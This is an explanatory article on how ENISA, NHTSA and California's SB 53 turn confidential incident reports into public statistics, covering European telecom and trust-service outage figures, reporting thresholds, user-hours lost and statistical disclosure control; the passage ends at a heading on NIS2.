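# Public statistics drawn from confidential incident reports: ENISA, NHTSA and California's SB 53

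## How a confidential incident report becomes a public figure

Many regulators require companies to report incidents, such as a telephone network failing or a car crashing while software is steering it. The regulator usually keeps most or all of each report confidential. Some regulators later publish figures drawn from these reports, so the public can learn how many incidents there were and what caused them, often without learning which companies had them.

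Three public bodies publish information drawn from confidential incident reports, or soon must. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, has published yearly figures on telecom incidents since 2012. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has required certain companies to report crashes of vehicles with driving automation since 2021, and it posts the reports online with some parts blanked out. California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The first public report on those incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official listing of reports owed to the Legislature.

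The three systems differ in how much they hide the identity of the company, country or person concerned. ENISA removes the names of operators and countries. SB 53 calls for "anonymized and aggregated" information. NHTSA publishes the name of the company that reported each crash and the make and model of the vehicle, and withholds only personal details and whatever the company has claimed as confidential business information.

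### One outage, step by step

In an invented example, a storm in an EU country brings down power lines and cuts cables in February 2024. One operator's mobile masts switch to batteries, the batteries run flat, and 200,000 customers lose service for ten hours.

Whether the operator must file depends on the reporting threshold, the size or kind of incident above which a filing is compulsory. In February 2024 the governing rule was Article 40 of the European Electronic Communications Code, which covered incidents with a "significant impact". Dekker and Vytogianni (2021), in *Technical Guideline on Incident Reporting under the EECC*, reproduce the tests: how many users lost service, for how long, over what area, how badly, and with what effect on the economy and society. Each country applied these in its own way. Assume the outage clears the national threshold, so the operator files with its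 national authority "without undue delay". (A broader directive, NIS2, replaced Article 40 in October 2024. ENISA summarises its timetable as an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a further report at one month.)

The national authority reviews the filing and decides what to pass on. Under Article 40, it sent ENISA a yearly summary of the most significant incidents, using a second, EU-wide set of thresholds, so an incident could meet the national threshold and still be left out of the European total. Mobile Europe's *Romania's telcos are fixing faults faster* reports that Romania's regulator, ANCOM, counted 861 telecom incidents in 2024. ANCOM judged that 10 of them had a national impact. ENISA counted 188 incidents across all of Europe that year.

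ENISA's *Incident Reporting with CIRAS v2 Manual* explains that, in the agency's current software, an official opens the country's list for the quarter and clicks on the incidents to include. According to the text of SB 53 that Counsel Stack reproduces, California's Cal OES must review filings from AI developers and may review those from the public, and its annual report covers only incidents that it has reviewed.

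Next, the authority turns the story into codes. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) uses a storm much like this one as an example. It gives the root cause as "natural phenomenon" and the detailed causes as heavy wind, cable cut, power cut and battery depletion. The authority also picks one of six incident types (here "service outage") and enters the services and equipment affected. Some of these choices require judgement. Power cuts also appear in ENISA's figures as a cause of system failures, so an official who thought the batteries should have lasted longer might plausibly have classed this incident as a system failure instead.

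An aggregate is a total, share or average computed over many filings. The storm report adds one to the count for natural phenomena and one to each of four detailed causes, so the detailed causes sum to more than the number of incidents. It also adds two million (200,000 users × 10 hours) to "user hours lost", ENISA's measure of impact.

ENISA keeps the coded record in a database that national authorities can search, and removes the operator and the country before publishing anything. It published its summary for 2024 in July 2025, seventeen months after the invented storm. If the storm had been real, it would have been one of 25 incidents listed under natural phenomena. Anyone who lived through it could probably guess that the figure included it, but could not identify it among the others.

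### Totals or rows

NHTSA instead publishes a record-level release, a file in which each report has its own row and some fields may be blank. The web page that carries the files, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, lists the fields, which include the reporting company, the vehicle, the month of the crash, the road surface and a narrative of events. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three of the published fields. Where NHTSA has done so, the field reads "REDACTED, MAY CONTAIN CONFIDENTIAL BUSINESS INFORMATION", wording set out in NHTSA's *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions*.

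With rows, outsiders can sort the crashes by company, regroup them, or check NHTSA's own charts, whereas readers of an aggregate table have only the categories that the agency chose. (ENISA's online tool allows some custom analysis, but it still hides country and operator.) However, counting rows overstates the number of crashes, because one crash can produce several rows when a company files updates or two companies report the same event. NHTSA adds an identifier that links reports of the same crash, though it warns that the link can fail when a field such as the vehicle number is missing or wrong.

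### Why filings stay confidential, and why something comes out

Confidentiality is usually defended as a way to encourage candour. A company that expects to see its filing in a newspaper has reason to write as little as the law allows, and the regulator then learns less. The Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026), guidance for UK government statisticians, applies this reasoning even to compulsory business surveys, where firms that do not trust the promise of confidentiality may send poor data. The same reasoning applies to incident reports, since a law can more easily compel a company to file than to be frank. NHTSA's order, for instance, requires companies to pass on new information they receive, but not to look for it. Still, NHTSA names the companies and the filings keep arriving, so candour does not seem to require complete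 secrecy. Outsiders cannot know how much fuller the narratives would be if they were private.

Trade secrets and security are narrower grounds for confidentiality. Recent commercial data can be valuable to a competitor, and an account of how an intruder got in may help another intruder. SB 53 therefore exempts filings from California's public records law and forbids Cal OES to publish anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. These are good reasons to withhold particular passages, sometimes only until an engineer has fixed the flaw, but weaker reasons to withhold the fact that an incident happened. The company claiming a trade secret also has an interest in keeping the information private, and CalMatters (2025) describes such claims as a common way for companies to avoid sharing information about their AI models.

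The public bears the risk and has some claim to know about it. According to an argument in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 572, a bill on crashes involving driver-assistance systems, the state would be "left in the dark" about the dangers without NHTSA's data. Companies and researchers can also learn from others' failures. In an April 2026 letter, the IIHS, a US road-safety institute funded by insurers, called NHTSA's order the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation. Incident data can also inform policy, and Dekker and Vytogianni list evaluating security measures and designing realistic crisis exercises among ENISA's purposes.

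Aggregates serve some of these purposes better than others. A legislator deciding whether to require longer-lasting batteries at mobile masts needs the total for power cuts but not the operators' names, but that total is almost useless to a customer choosing an operator. Confidentiality also need not be absolute. Article 40 let a national authority tell the public about a single incident where disclosure was in the public interest, and SB 53 lets Cal OES send whole filings to the Legislature, the Governor and federal or state agencies.

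### How statisticians hide one company in a table

Removing names is often not enough, because a figure can identify a company even without its name. Re-identification means working out who is behind an anonymised figure, usually with the help of other public information. Statistical offices guard against it with standard methods known as statistical disclosure control. An invented table can illustrate these methods. Its figures are millions of user hours lost in one country in one year.

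| Cause | Mobile | Fixed line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storms | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Software faults | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Attacks | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 99 | 71 | 170 |

Suppose at least five operators contributed to every cell except attacks on mobile networks, which had only one. Publishing the 9 would reveal that operator's losses. A minimum cell count prevents this, and the UK's Statistics of Trade Act sets it at five businesses. For data about people, the Government Analysis Function treats counts of one or two as unsafe in all but the largest areas, because in a cell of two each person can subtract themselves and identify the other.

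The 50 for software faults on mobile networks passes that test with five operators, but suppose that one of them accounts for 46. A dominance rule catches this. It declares a cell unsafe if the top *n* contributors supply more than *k* per cent of the total; one of the guidance's example settings is one contributor and 75 per cent, and here the share is 92. A related test, the p% rule, asks what a rival inside the cell could work out. With a total of $T$ and largest contributions $x_1$ and $x_2$, the cell is safe at 10 per cent only if

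$$T - x_1 - x_2 \geq 0.1\,x_1$$

If the second-largest operator lost 2, the left side is 50 − 46 − 2 = 2 and the right side is 4.6, so the cell fails. That operator could subtract its own 2 from 50 and conclude that its rival lost no more than 48, which is about 4 per cent above the true figure. Statisticians keep their settings secret because knowing them makes such guesses more accurate.

If the regulator blanks only the 9 and the 50, anyone can restore them by subtraction: 80 − 30 is 50, and 30 − 21 is 9. The regulator therefore has to blank the 30 and the 21 in the fixed-line column as well, which statisticians call secondary suppression. An outsider can then work out only that the missing 50 is between 29 and 59. But the attacked operator knows its own 9, and the two blanked cells in the mobile column add up to 59, so it can subtract to get 50. To prevent that, the regulator must also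 blank the storm row, which leaves only the totals. Small tables often end up this way. The Government Analysis Function gives a worked example in which a table of benefit claimants becomes safe but has "little useful information" in it.

Blanking cells does not generally protect against differencing, the comparison of two published tables. Say the regulator reports 30 million user hours lost to attacks in a first edition in March, and 37 million in a second in September, after one late filing. The late incident accounts for the extra 7 million hours, which neither edition would have revealed alone. If the press has covered only one attack that came to light over the summer, readers can link that figure to the organisation attacked. Rounding helps. If the regulator rounds to the nearest five, an incident count that rises from 11 to 12 appears as 10 in both editions. Another defence is to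 add small random changes, so that a four might appear as a five. This is particularly effective against differencing, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Statistical Disclosure Control and Differential Privacy* (2024).

Each of these methods reduces detail or accuracy. In 2026 the US Commerce Department steered its statistical agencies away from random changes and toward grouping, rounding and withholding. The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce’s Order on Disclosure Avoidance (DAO 216-26)* (2026) fairly points out that this shifts the trade-off without removing it, since the published numbers are unaltered but there are fewer of them.

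Neither these British rules nor the Commerce order binds ENISA, NHTSA or Cal OES. ENISA publishes counts of one, such as a single near miss in 2024. This is probably harmless, because the operator and country are removed and the report could have come from any of many operators across Europe. A count of one would be riskier where only a few AI developers could have filed the report.

### What a count can and cannot support

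To convert a count of incidents into a rate, a reader must divide it by a measure of exposure, such as miles driven or users served. If one company reports 40 crashes over 20 million miles and another reports 10 over one million, the first has four times as many crashes but a fifth of the crash rate. NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, and it warns that its counts are not adjusted for exposure.

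Counts can also change while the underlying danger stays the same. Statisticians call it a series break when a change in rules, definitions or reporters makes earlier and later figures not directly comparable. NHTSA changed its order in June 2025. Less severe crashes of self-driving vehicles now have to be reported only if they meet a property-damage threshold, and usually only one company reports each crash. Both changes reduce the number of reports even if the roads are no safer. In Europe, changes in the rules have mostly raised the count. Naydenov and colleagues caution that most countries have lowered their reporting thresholds in recent years, and suggest that a peak in 2021 and 2022 may have occurred because internet messaging and calling services had to start reporting.

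Changes in how diligently companies look for incidents are the hardest to detect. A carmaker whose vehicles transmit crash data automatically will hear of more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, and so will report more. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* recounts two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver-assistance system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other after a month, when federal investigators contacted the company. Without the post and the investigators' contact, the crashes might have been missing from NHTSA's files, which would have made Ford's crash count look better.

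## ENISA's yearly summary of telecom outages in Europe

The EU first required telecom operators to report security incidents in its 2009 reform of telecoms rules. The requirement, Article 13a of the Framework Directive, came into force in 2011. According to ENISA's *Technical Guideline on Incident Reporting*, the manual for that earlier regime, national authorities sent ENISA their first yearly summaries in spring 2012, covering incidents from 2011.

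Most of these "security incidents" are ordinary outages. In 2024, 178 of the 188 incidents were service outages. Over the years, the authorities agreed to focus on failures of a network or service, whatever the cause, so the dataset can include outages caused by squirrels cutting a cable (an example from Dekker and Vytogianni) as well as those caused by a hacker.

The European Electronic Communications Code, which the EU adopted in 2018, took effect at the end of 2020 and replaced Article 13a with Article 40. Operators now had to report breaches of confidentiality as well as outages. The duty also extended to "over-the-top" services, the messaging and calling apps such as WhatsApp and Viber that run over other companies' networks. Those apps soon dominated ENISA's figures. Under NIS2, which has since replaced Article 40, countries send ENISA a summary every three months.

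Each national authority decided how to run the first of these flows. Dekker and Vytogianni describe three unnamed countries. One set its thresholds fairly high, accepted reports by email, fax, phone or letter days after the event, and filed them by hand without a database. Another asked for a brief report within hours and a full one within weeks. A third also collected reports of relatively small incidents, including some at critical sites where no service had failed, and shared anonymised statistics with the operators. ENISA's European totals combine data from the various national systems.

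### Which outages reach the European total

ENISA and the national authorities agreed on common thresholds for the yearly summary. An outage belongs in the summary if it meets the thresholds in any row of this table.

| Outage lasts more than | and affects more than this share of the service's users in the country |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15% |
| 2 hours | 10% |
| 4 hours | 5% |
| 6 hours | 2% |
| 8 hours | 1% |

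It also belongs there if it causes at least one million lost user hours, for example when half a million people lose service for two hours. This absolute test leaves out incidents that affect fewer than 25,000 connections or last less than an hour. For breaches of confidentiality, the threshold is 1% of the service's national users, with no minimum duration.

The percentage thresholds bring in outages from small countries that would be minor in larger ones. If 60,000 customers lose mobile service for five hours in a country with one million users, the outage affects 6% of users and qualifies. In a country with 40 million users, the same outage affects 0.15% and amounts to only 300,000 user hours, so it meets neither test.

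An incident below these numbers can still qualify because of its circumstances. The guideline mentions outages that cut off an island, block calls to the emergency number 112, fall on an election day, affect a prime minister or make the evening news. The national authority may also include incidents that meet none of these criteria.

This discretion probably matters a good deal. ENISA's software labels an outage "very large" from one million user hours upward, and "minor" at 100,000 or fewer if the official has ticked no aggravating circumstance. Naydenov and colleagues report that 92 of the 188 incidents in 2024 were very large, 52 large and 44 minor. Officials can overrule the label, so it matches the thresholds only roughly. Still, about half of the incidents seem to have been included on some basis other than the million-hour test, and at least some of the 44 minor ones were probably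 included because an official chose to send them.

### What the form records

The national authority estimates how many users an outage affected. For a mobile mast, it uses normal traffic, so if a mast that serves 1,000 users an hour fails for an hour, the estimate is 1,000. Operators that sell capacity to resellers may not know how many customers the resellers have, and then the authority has to guess. The duration includes only the time the service is down. If a storm cuts the power at midnight, batteries keep the service running until 4 a.m. and service returns at 7 a.m., the duration is three hours.

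The form lists four main root causes. "Human errors" are mistakes in operating equipment or following procedures. "System failures" include broken hardware and software and flaws in manuals and policies, so a generator that fails because nobody put it on the maintenance schedule is a system failure. "Natural phenomena" include floods and wildlife, and "malicious actions" include hacking and arson. A fifth label, "third-party failure", is added to one of these four when the incident began outside the operator's control. For example, when a road builder's digger cuts a cable, the authority records both a human error and a third-party failure.

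Human error and system failure are hard to separate in practice. *Telecom Security Incidents 2020* (Gogou and Dekker, 2021) includes six sample incidents from that year. In one, planned maintenance went wrong and took down fixed and mobile internet services. The form lists the root cause as a system failure, but the comment underneath cites "a cascade of human errors". Authorities also regularly classify some botched software updates as human errors and others as system failures. In 2020 the split was 60% human errors and 40% system failures.

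The six printed samples omit the operator, country and date but include other details. One describes a failed software change that disrupted emergency calls to 50 answering points nationwide. The comment on the botched maintenance adds that media coverage was "huge" because the country had just had several major incidents within a few weeks. Someone who followed the news there could probably name the operator. The anonymity mainly hinders people in other countries and anyone who wants to collect the incidents systematically.

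Anyone can use the public side of CIRAS, ENISA's online incident tool, to draw custom graphs from the accumulated data, such as a graph of one cause over several years. The same anonymity applies to these graphs.

The printed reports still sometimes expose a single incident. Naydenov and colleagues report that arson caused 2 million lost user hours in 2023 in just one incident, so the figure is one operator's exact loss. The minimum cell counts that statistical offices use would have prevented its publication. The harm is probably slight, since a reader would first have to work out which European operator had the fire.

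### User hours lost

ENISA adds up the user hours lost (users multiplied by hours) as well as counting incidents, because a village outage and a national one each count as one incident. In 2024, outages cost 1,743 million user hours. The EU has about 450 million inhabitants, so the average loss was nearly four hours per inhabitant.

The measure multiplies the number of users affected by the hours they lose service, and both can be very large, so one event can outweigh all the others. In a hypothetical year with 100 outages, 99 of them each cause the loss of 2 million user hours, or 198 million together. In the hundredth, a fire destroys a switching centre and five million customers lose service for 100 hours, which adds 500 million. The fire accounts for 72% of the year's 698 million lost user hours and raises the average to about 7 million per outage, although the typical outage caused the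 loss of only 2 million. If the next year has 100 outages of the typical size, the total drops by 71%. A reader who saw only the totals might conclude that the networks had become far more reliable, when the only difference was that there was no fire.

*Telecom Security Incidents 2021* (Malatras, Bafoutsou and colleagues, 2022) reports 168 incidents and 5,106 million user hours lost, an average of 30.4 million per incident, up from 4.9 million in 2020. Most of the increase came from a single failure of an over-the-top service across the EU, which three countries reported separately and "in three different ways". Human errors at over-the-top services accounted for 4,442 million of the user hours. If all of those hours came from that failure, the other 165 reports average about 4 million, slightly less than the 2020 average.

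The failure also distorted the breakdown by cause. Human errors account for 91% of the user hours lost in 2021, but that share falls to about 29% if the failure is excluded, and system failures become the largest cause at 55%.

ENISA's own guideline should have prevented at least part of this. Under that guideline, cross-border services are supposed to assess an incident's impact within national borders, so the three countries' reports should have covered separate groups of users. Malatras and colleagues attribute the skew to both the EU-wide user base and the triple reporting, which suggests that at least one report counted users all over Europe. They flag the problem prominently and call for clearer rules, but they left the 4,442 million in the total, and later editions still include it.

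User hours are also a poor measure of how much an outage mattered to the people it affected. An outage that cuts off five million people for 100 hours produces the same figure as one that cuts off 100 million people for five hours, although each person in the first outage loses service for 20 times as long. The measure counts an hour without emergency calls the same as an hour without video.

### The series since 2012

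The table below shows the number of incidents and the share attributed to each root cause. The first row combines all years up to 2019, and its figures are approximate, calculated by subtracting later years from ENISA's running totals. This row may include incidents from 2011, because ENISA has described 2012 to 2020, which is nine years, as ten. The 2022 figures come from *Telecom Security Incidents 2022* (Lule, 2024). EFTA is the European Free Trade Association, whose members are outside the EU.

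| Year | Countries reporting | Incidents | System failures | Human errors | Natural phenomena | Malicious actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2019 | – | 1,093 | 66% | 19% | 10% | 5% |
| 2020 | 26 EU, 2 EFTA | 170 | 61% | 26% | 9% | 4% |
| 2021 | 26 EU, 2 EFTA | 168 | 59% | 23% | 10% | 8% |
| 2022 | 26 EU, 2 EFTA | 155 | 72% | 15% | 6% | 6% |
| 2023 | 26 EU, 1 EFTA | 156 | 62% | 21% | 8% | 10% |
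| 2024 | 26 EU, 2 EFTA | 188 | 60% | 19% | 13% | 8% |

User hours are much less stable. The next table gives them in millions.

| Year | Total | System failures | Human errors | Natural phenomena | Malicious actions | Average per incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 841 | 419 | 351 | 58 | 13 | 4.9 |
| 2021 | 5,106 | 363 | 4,632 | 41 | 70 | 30.4 |
| 2022 | 11,209 | 10,481 | 135 | 168 | 425 | 72.3 |
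| 2023 | 3,906 | 3,439 | 181 | 72 | 214 | 25.0 |
| 2024 | 1,743 | 548 | 402 | 605 | 184 | 9.3 |

Gogou and Dekker put the loss at around 900 million user hours a year from 2018 to 2020. The headline of an ENISA notice, *A billion user hours lost in EU telecoms due to security incidents*, gives a rounder figure for 2019.

ENISA seems never to have published a separate edition for 2023. That year's figures appear as comparisons in the 2024 edition, without the detailed breakdowns that other years received. No edition for 2025 seems to have appeared by early December 2026. It may simply be late: the editions for 2020, 2021 and 2024 each came out the following July, but the 2022 edition did not come out until March 2024. Or the series may have ended with Article 40.

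### Comparing one year with another

The number of incidents rose by 20.5%, from 156 in 2023 to 188 in 2024, the highest in the series. User hours lost fell by 55%. Naydenov and colleagues conclude that Europe's networks and processes are probably becoming more resilient. This may be true, but the figures are weak evidence for it.

User hours lost to faulty software changes and updates fell from 2,731 million in 2023 to 524 million in 2024, a slightly larger drop than the drop in the total. Losses from all other causes rose from 1,175 million to 1,219 million, and floods, storms and human errors each caused larger losses than the year before. The improvement therefore came from fewer or smaller software failures, possibly only one or two fewer, and it is hard to tell from one such year whether operators had learned to test their updates or had been lucky.

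The trend also depends on the starting year. Naydenov and colleagues describe a decline over the last three years, from the 2022 peak back to the level of a decade ago. But user hours in 2024 were double those in 2020.

Over-the-top services cause a break in the series in 2021. Nobody reported an incident at such a service in 2020, but by 2022 they appeared in 26% of incidents and accounted for 10,025 million of the 11,209 million user hours lost. Without them, the totals are 841 million for 2020, 657 million for 2021 and 1,184 million for 2022. The published total rose thirteenfold from 2020 to 2022, while the loss on ordinary networks rose by about 40%. Lule warned that the new data would need three years to settle. At most a dozen faulty updates, all recorded as system failures, caused most of the 2022 loss, at 8,527 million user hours.

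ENISA also introduced new criteria for the yearly summary in 2020, and most countries had lowered their own thresholds in the years before. Lower national thresholds need not change the European total, because an outage that meets the European criteria presumably met most of the old national ones. But lower thresholds give officials more small incidents to choose from, and they may pass some on. All the editions from 2020 onward warn readers to compare years with caution, yet they describe trends fairly freely. The 2021 and 2022 editions, for example, noted a decline in very large incidents since 2017 and attributed it to the operators' growing maturity. Very large incidents then rose from 62 in 2021 to 92 in 2024.

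Some apparent trends may come from how officials fill in the form. Cable cuts made up 5% of incidents in 2022, 11% in 2023 and 21% in 2024. Yet according to Naydenov and colleagues, they accounted for "almost zero" lost user hours in 2023, which is strange because national authorities considered all of that year's cable cuts, about 17 of them, significant. Transmission nodes, a type of network equipment, were involved in 14% of incidents in 2024 and none in 2023. It seems more likely that officials began to tick these boxes than that the equipment suddenly began to fail. The share of third-party failures likewise jumped from 9% in 2018 to 32% in 2019.

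Some figures are also inconsistent. The 2024 edition gives the number of third-party failures in 2023 as 52 in one part and 38 in another, so the rise to 65 in 2024 is either 25% or 71%. The number of EU countries that reported is 26 on one page and 25 on another. Such errors are normal in a long report, but the underlying records aren't published, so readers can't work out which figures are right.

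### Romania's 861 incidents

National figures indicate how much the European count leaves out. Romania recorded 861 incidents in 2024 under its own rules, more than four times ENISA's total for 28 countries. ANCOM, the Romanian regulator, puts the total loss at 154 million user hours, an average of about 179,000 per incident. That is less than a fifth of the one million user hours that automatically qualify an outage for the European summary, so most of Romania's incidents were probably too small to be included. The number that ANCOM passed on to ENISA is not public.

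These figures do not mean that Romania's networks are unusually bad, because a regulator that asks for reports of small incidents will receive many of them. A neighbouring country with a high threshold might report a few dozen incidents even if its networks performed equally well. The 861 also cannot be used as a multiplier for Europe as a whole, since thresholds differ from country to country.

The causes look quite different at the national level. ANCOM attributes 798 of the 861 incidents, or 93%, to external causes: power outages, unauthorised works, cut fibre-optic cables and trouble in partner networks. It attributes 40, or 5%, to system errors, whereas system failures made up 60% of incidents in ENISA's data for the same year. Part of the gap must come from definitions, because ENISA has no separate category for external causes and counts many outages that begin with a power cut as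 system failures. Incident size probably plays a part too, because a power cut usually disables the masts in one district, while a bad software update can take down a whole network and so be large enough to appear in the European summary. ENISA's data doesn't name countries, so nobody outside the authorities can tell how much each explanation contributes.

Incidents from natural phenomena also moved in different directions in Romania and Europe. ANCOM's count fell from 45 in 2023 to 15 in 2024, while the European count roughly doubled, from 12 to 25, and the European user hours lost to these incidents rose more than eightfold. Total user hours lost fell in both, with Romania's down 70% from 512 million. ANCOM credits faster repairs and has the repair times to support this, so its case for better performance is stronger than ENISA's.

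ANCOM reports 938 incidents in Romania for 2025. The average number of users affected was 15,344, down from 20,915 the year before. ENISA has not yet published a comparable trend for Europe.

### What readers learned

System failures were the most common root cause in every year from 2012 to 2024, and made up about 65% of the 1,930 incidents. This pattern held through every change in thresholds and services, so the reporting rules are unlikely to explain it. The exact share is uncertain because the boundary between system failures and human error is loose.

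Faulty software changes stand out in that category. Gogou and Dekker counted 220 incidents involving them over the first decade of reporting, with a combined loss of 2,176 million user hours. In 2020 such changes caused 24% of incidents and 41% of the hours lost. In 2024 they caused 15% of incidents and 30% of the hours, more than any other detailed cause. Operators can often choose when to make software changes, which gives them some control over the damage. The botched maintenance of 2020 had limited consequences because the operator had scheduled the work late at night.

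Malicious actions account for only 6% of incidents over the whole period, and for 4 to 10% in each year since 2020. Nearly half of the malicious incidents were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic until it stops responding. In 2024, however, most of the damage was physical. Three cases of arson caused the loss of 93 million user hours, seven cable cuts 61 million and three cable thefts 30 million, which add up to the category's total of 184 million.

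These figures leave out some attacks because ENISA's data consist mostly of outages, and a spy who copies call records does not cause one. Gogou and Dekker acknowledge that small, targeted attacks such as SIM swapping, in which a fraudster takes over someone's phone number, also stay "under the radar". The worst year for malicious actions was 2022, when they caused the loss of 425 million user hours, and that loss remains largely unexplained. The year's five denial-of-service attacks account for only 1 million, and Lule notes that the authorities provided no information about the technical cause of much of the rest.

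Telecom networks' dependence on electricity is visible in both the European and the national data. Power cuts that the authorities recorded under system failures caused the loss of 1,048 million user hours in 2022 and 160 million in 2024. Power cuts were also the most common detailed cause of incidents from natural phenomena over the whole period. In Romania, power supply problems caused over 55% of incidents in 2024 and 61% in 2025. In a bad year, weather can matter more than power problems. Eight floods in 2024 caused the loss of 318 million user hours, about 40 million each.

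In 2024 the authorities also flagged 65 incidents, 35% of the total, as third-party failures. Of these, 42 were system failures and 19 were human errors. The third-party share had fallen from 29% to 22% in 2021, which Malatras and colleagues took as a sign that operators had begun to protect their supply chains better. The later rise does not fit that interpretation, though the third-party figures are among the least reliable in the series.

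There is little direct evidence that the European figures changed a policy. Jakub Boratyński, then an acting director in the European Commission's digital department, welcomed the figures for 2019 as "hard numbers" that help prevent future incidents. ENISA says its reports support policymaking but doesn't name a law or standard that resulted from them. The changes it documents mostly concern the reporting itself, such as a tool for uploading many incidents at once and plans for a better list of malicious causes. The link between a problem and a rule is clearer in Romania, where the regulator ANCOM set requirements for backup electricity in its Decision 70/2024. ANCOM presents the decision as an answer to the power outages that dominate its incident data, but those data are national and include the small incidents that the European figures leave out.

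### What anonymity kept from them

An operator cannot use ENISA's figures to compare itself with its rivals. Nobody outside the authorities can check whether the 188 incidents of 2024 came evenly from 28 countries or mostly from five, or whether a country that reported few had good networks or a lax regulator. One EU country was missing each year, and ENISA does not say which. Readers also cannot adjust the figures for a country that changed its threshold, which would be the most useful correction.

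Anonymity does little to conceal which companies had the largest incidents. When a messaging service fails across the whole EU, hundreds of millions of people may notice, and few services are that large. ENISA can hardly have protected the company by withholding identifying details about the 2021 failure, but it prevented readers from comparing the 4,442 million user hours with what the company and the press had said about the length of the outage, and from learning which three countries had reported it.

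ENISA argues, with some justification, that leaving out countries and providers makes reporting less sensitive. Many European countries have only a few large mobile operators, so readers could often identify a company from a table by country. Yet ANCOM's summaries include a lot of geographic detail without naming operators. In 2025 it counted 95 incidents in Vaslui county, 28 in Bucharest and 5 in Botoșani. ENISA could probably publish similar figures for groups of countries, or publish only the number of incidents each authority submitted. Either would let readers see whether a record year like 2024 reflects more outages across Europe or a few regulators starting to send more reports.

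## European summaries for digital trust services and critical sectors

Besides incident reports from telecom operators, ENISA's statistics draw on yearly summaries about trust services, which it has collected since 2016. Trust services make electronic documents legally reliable. A trust service provider checks who a customer is and issues a digital certificate that ties the customer to a cryptographic key. The customer can then sign a contract or a tax return electronically, and anyone can check the signature against the certificate. Organisations use electronic seals in much the same way to show that a document is theirs and unaltered. Timestamps prove when a document existed, and website certificates confirm who runs a site.

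Article 19 of the EU's 2014 eIDAS Regulation required trust service providers to notify a national supervisory body of any security breach with a significant impact on the service or on the personal data it held. Each body sent ENISA a summary once a year, and ENISA published the combined figures without naming countries or providers.

### Six incidents and 92% of the hours

*Annual Report Trust Services Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) covers 21 EU member states and three EFTA countries, which together reported 44 incidents. Half of the 24 countries reported none. A country may report none because nothing went wrong, because it has few providers, or because its providers don't report incidents. The published figures don't show which explanation applies.

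User hours lost are distributed very differently from incidents. The hours below are in millions.

| Cause | Incidents, 2023 | User hours, 2023 | Incidents, 2024 | User hours, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 40 | 1 | 28 | 42 |
| Human errors | 14 | 43 | 10 | 4 |
| Malicious actions | 9 | 3,140 | 6 | 571 |
| Total | 63 | 3,184 | 44 | 618 |

Malicious actions caused 14% of the incidents in 2024 but more than 92% of the user hours lost, or 571 million hours. The six malicious incidents averaged about 95 million hours each, compared with about 1.2 million for each of the other 38. A single attack could have caused nearly all of the malicious losses. For example, if an attack forced a provider with four million users to suspend electronic signatures for six days, 576 million user hours would be lost. ENISA does not publish the hours for each incident, so readers can't tell whether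 most of the loss came from one attack or was spread across all six.

The same few incidents explain why total user hours lost fell by four-fifths from 2023 to 2024. Excluding malicious actions, the total rose only slightly, from 44 million to about 47 million. The hours lost to each of the other causes are unstable too. System failures accounted for 42 times as many lost hours in 2024 as in 2023, although there were fewer of them.

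Lost hours are also hard to interpret when an attacker steals data but the service keeps running. Three of the six malicious incidents involved tampering with personal data, and Naydenov and colleagues do not explain how supervisors counted the hours. Two of their anonymised examples suggest how a breach can turn into an outage. In one, someone leaked the credentials for certain signatures, and the provider revoked the certificates. In the other, ransomware hit a provider without reaching the systems behind its trust services, but the provider disconnected everything as a precaution. The form lists that outage under malicious actions, so the category includes some hours lost because a provider chose to disconnect its own systems.

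Incident totals are hard to compare across years because the countries reporting incidents change. ENISA had summaries from 27 member states and three EFTA countries for 2023, six more than for 2024, and Naydenov and colleagues warn that this may explain the fall in incidents. In 2016, 26 of 27 summaries reported no incidents, but by 2022 only 13 did, so part of the growth in reported incidents over that period must come from countries that had previously reported none. The number of "large" incidents rose from 3 in 2020 to 27 in 2024. Naydenov and colleagues present this rise as a key finding, though they also call for a more consistent way of judging impact across countries.

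The shares of causes are more stable than the hours. System failures caused 166 of the 287 incidents from 2017 to 2024, human errors 75, malicious actions 43 and natural phenomena 3. Weather matters much less in trust services than in telecoms, presumably because certificate providers have no masts or roadside cables.

### Energy, health and transport under the first NIS Directive

The first Directive on Security of Network and Information Systems (NIS) extended compulsory reporting beyond telecoms and trust services in 2018. EUbusiness lists the seven sectors it covered: energy, transport, banking, financial infrastructure, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. Each government had to identify its "operators of essential services" in these sectors, and those operators had to notify national authorities of significant incidents. Certain digital services, such as search engines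 and cloud providers, also had to report.

Each country's "single point of contact" sent a yearly summary to the Cooperation Group, a body of national governments, the European Commission and ENISA. The summary gave the number of notifications, the nature of the incidents and the actions authorities had taken. It had to be anonymous because, according to a recital in the Directive's text on the Cyber Policy Portal, the Group did not need companies' identities to exchange best practice. The summaries were written for officials, and their anonymity kept operators' identities from other governments.

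Published editions are hard to find. ENISA's older web page *Incident Reporting* describes annual reports and an online charting tool for telecoms and trust services, but for the NIS Directive it mentions only guidance and support. The public therefore had much less information about how often European hospitals or power companies filed reports than about telephone networks. ENISA later added figures from critical sectors to the public charts in CIRAS, its incident tool.

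Any European total from this system would have been hard to interpret, because governments disagreed about who had to report. Agence Europe's *Commission is doing its best to monitor network security directive* gives the results of a Commission evaluation from 2018 and 2019. The number of operators each member state identified ranged from 20 to 10,897, with an average of 633. The EU then had 28 members, so that average implies at most about 17,700 operators, more than 60% of them in a single country. If every operator had been equally likely to suffer an incident, most of the reports would have come from that country. The number of services listed as essential also varied, from 12 in one member state to 87 in another.

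### What NIS2 requires, and who sees the results

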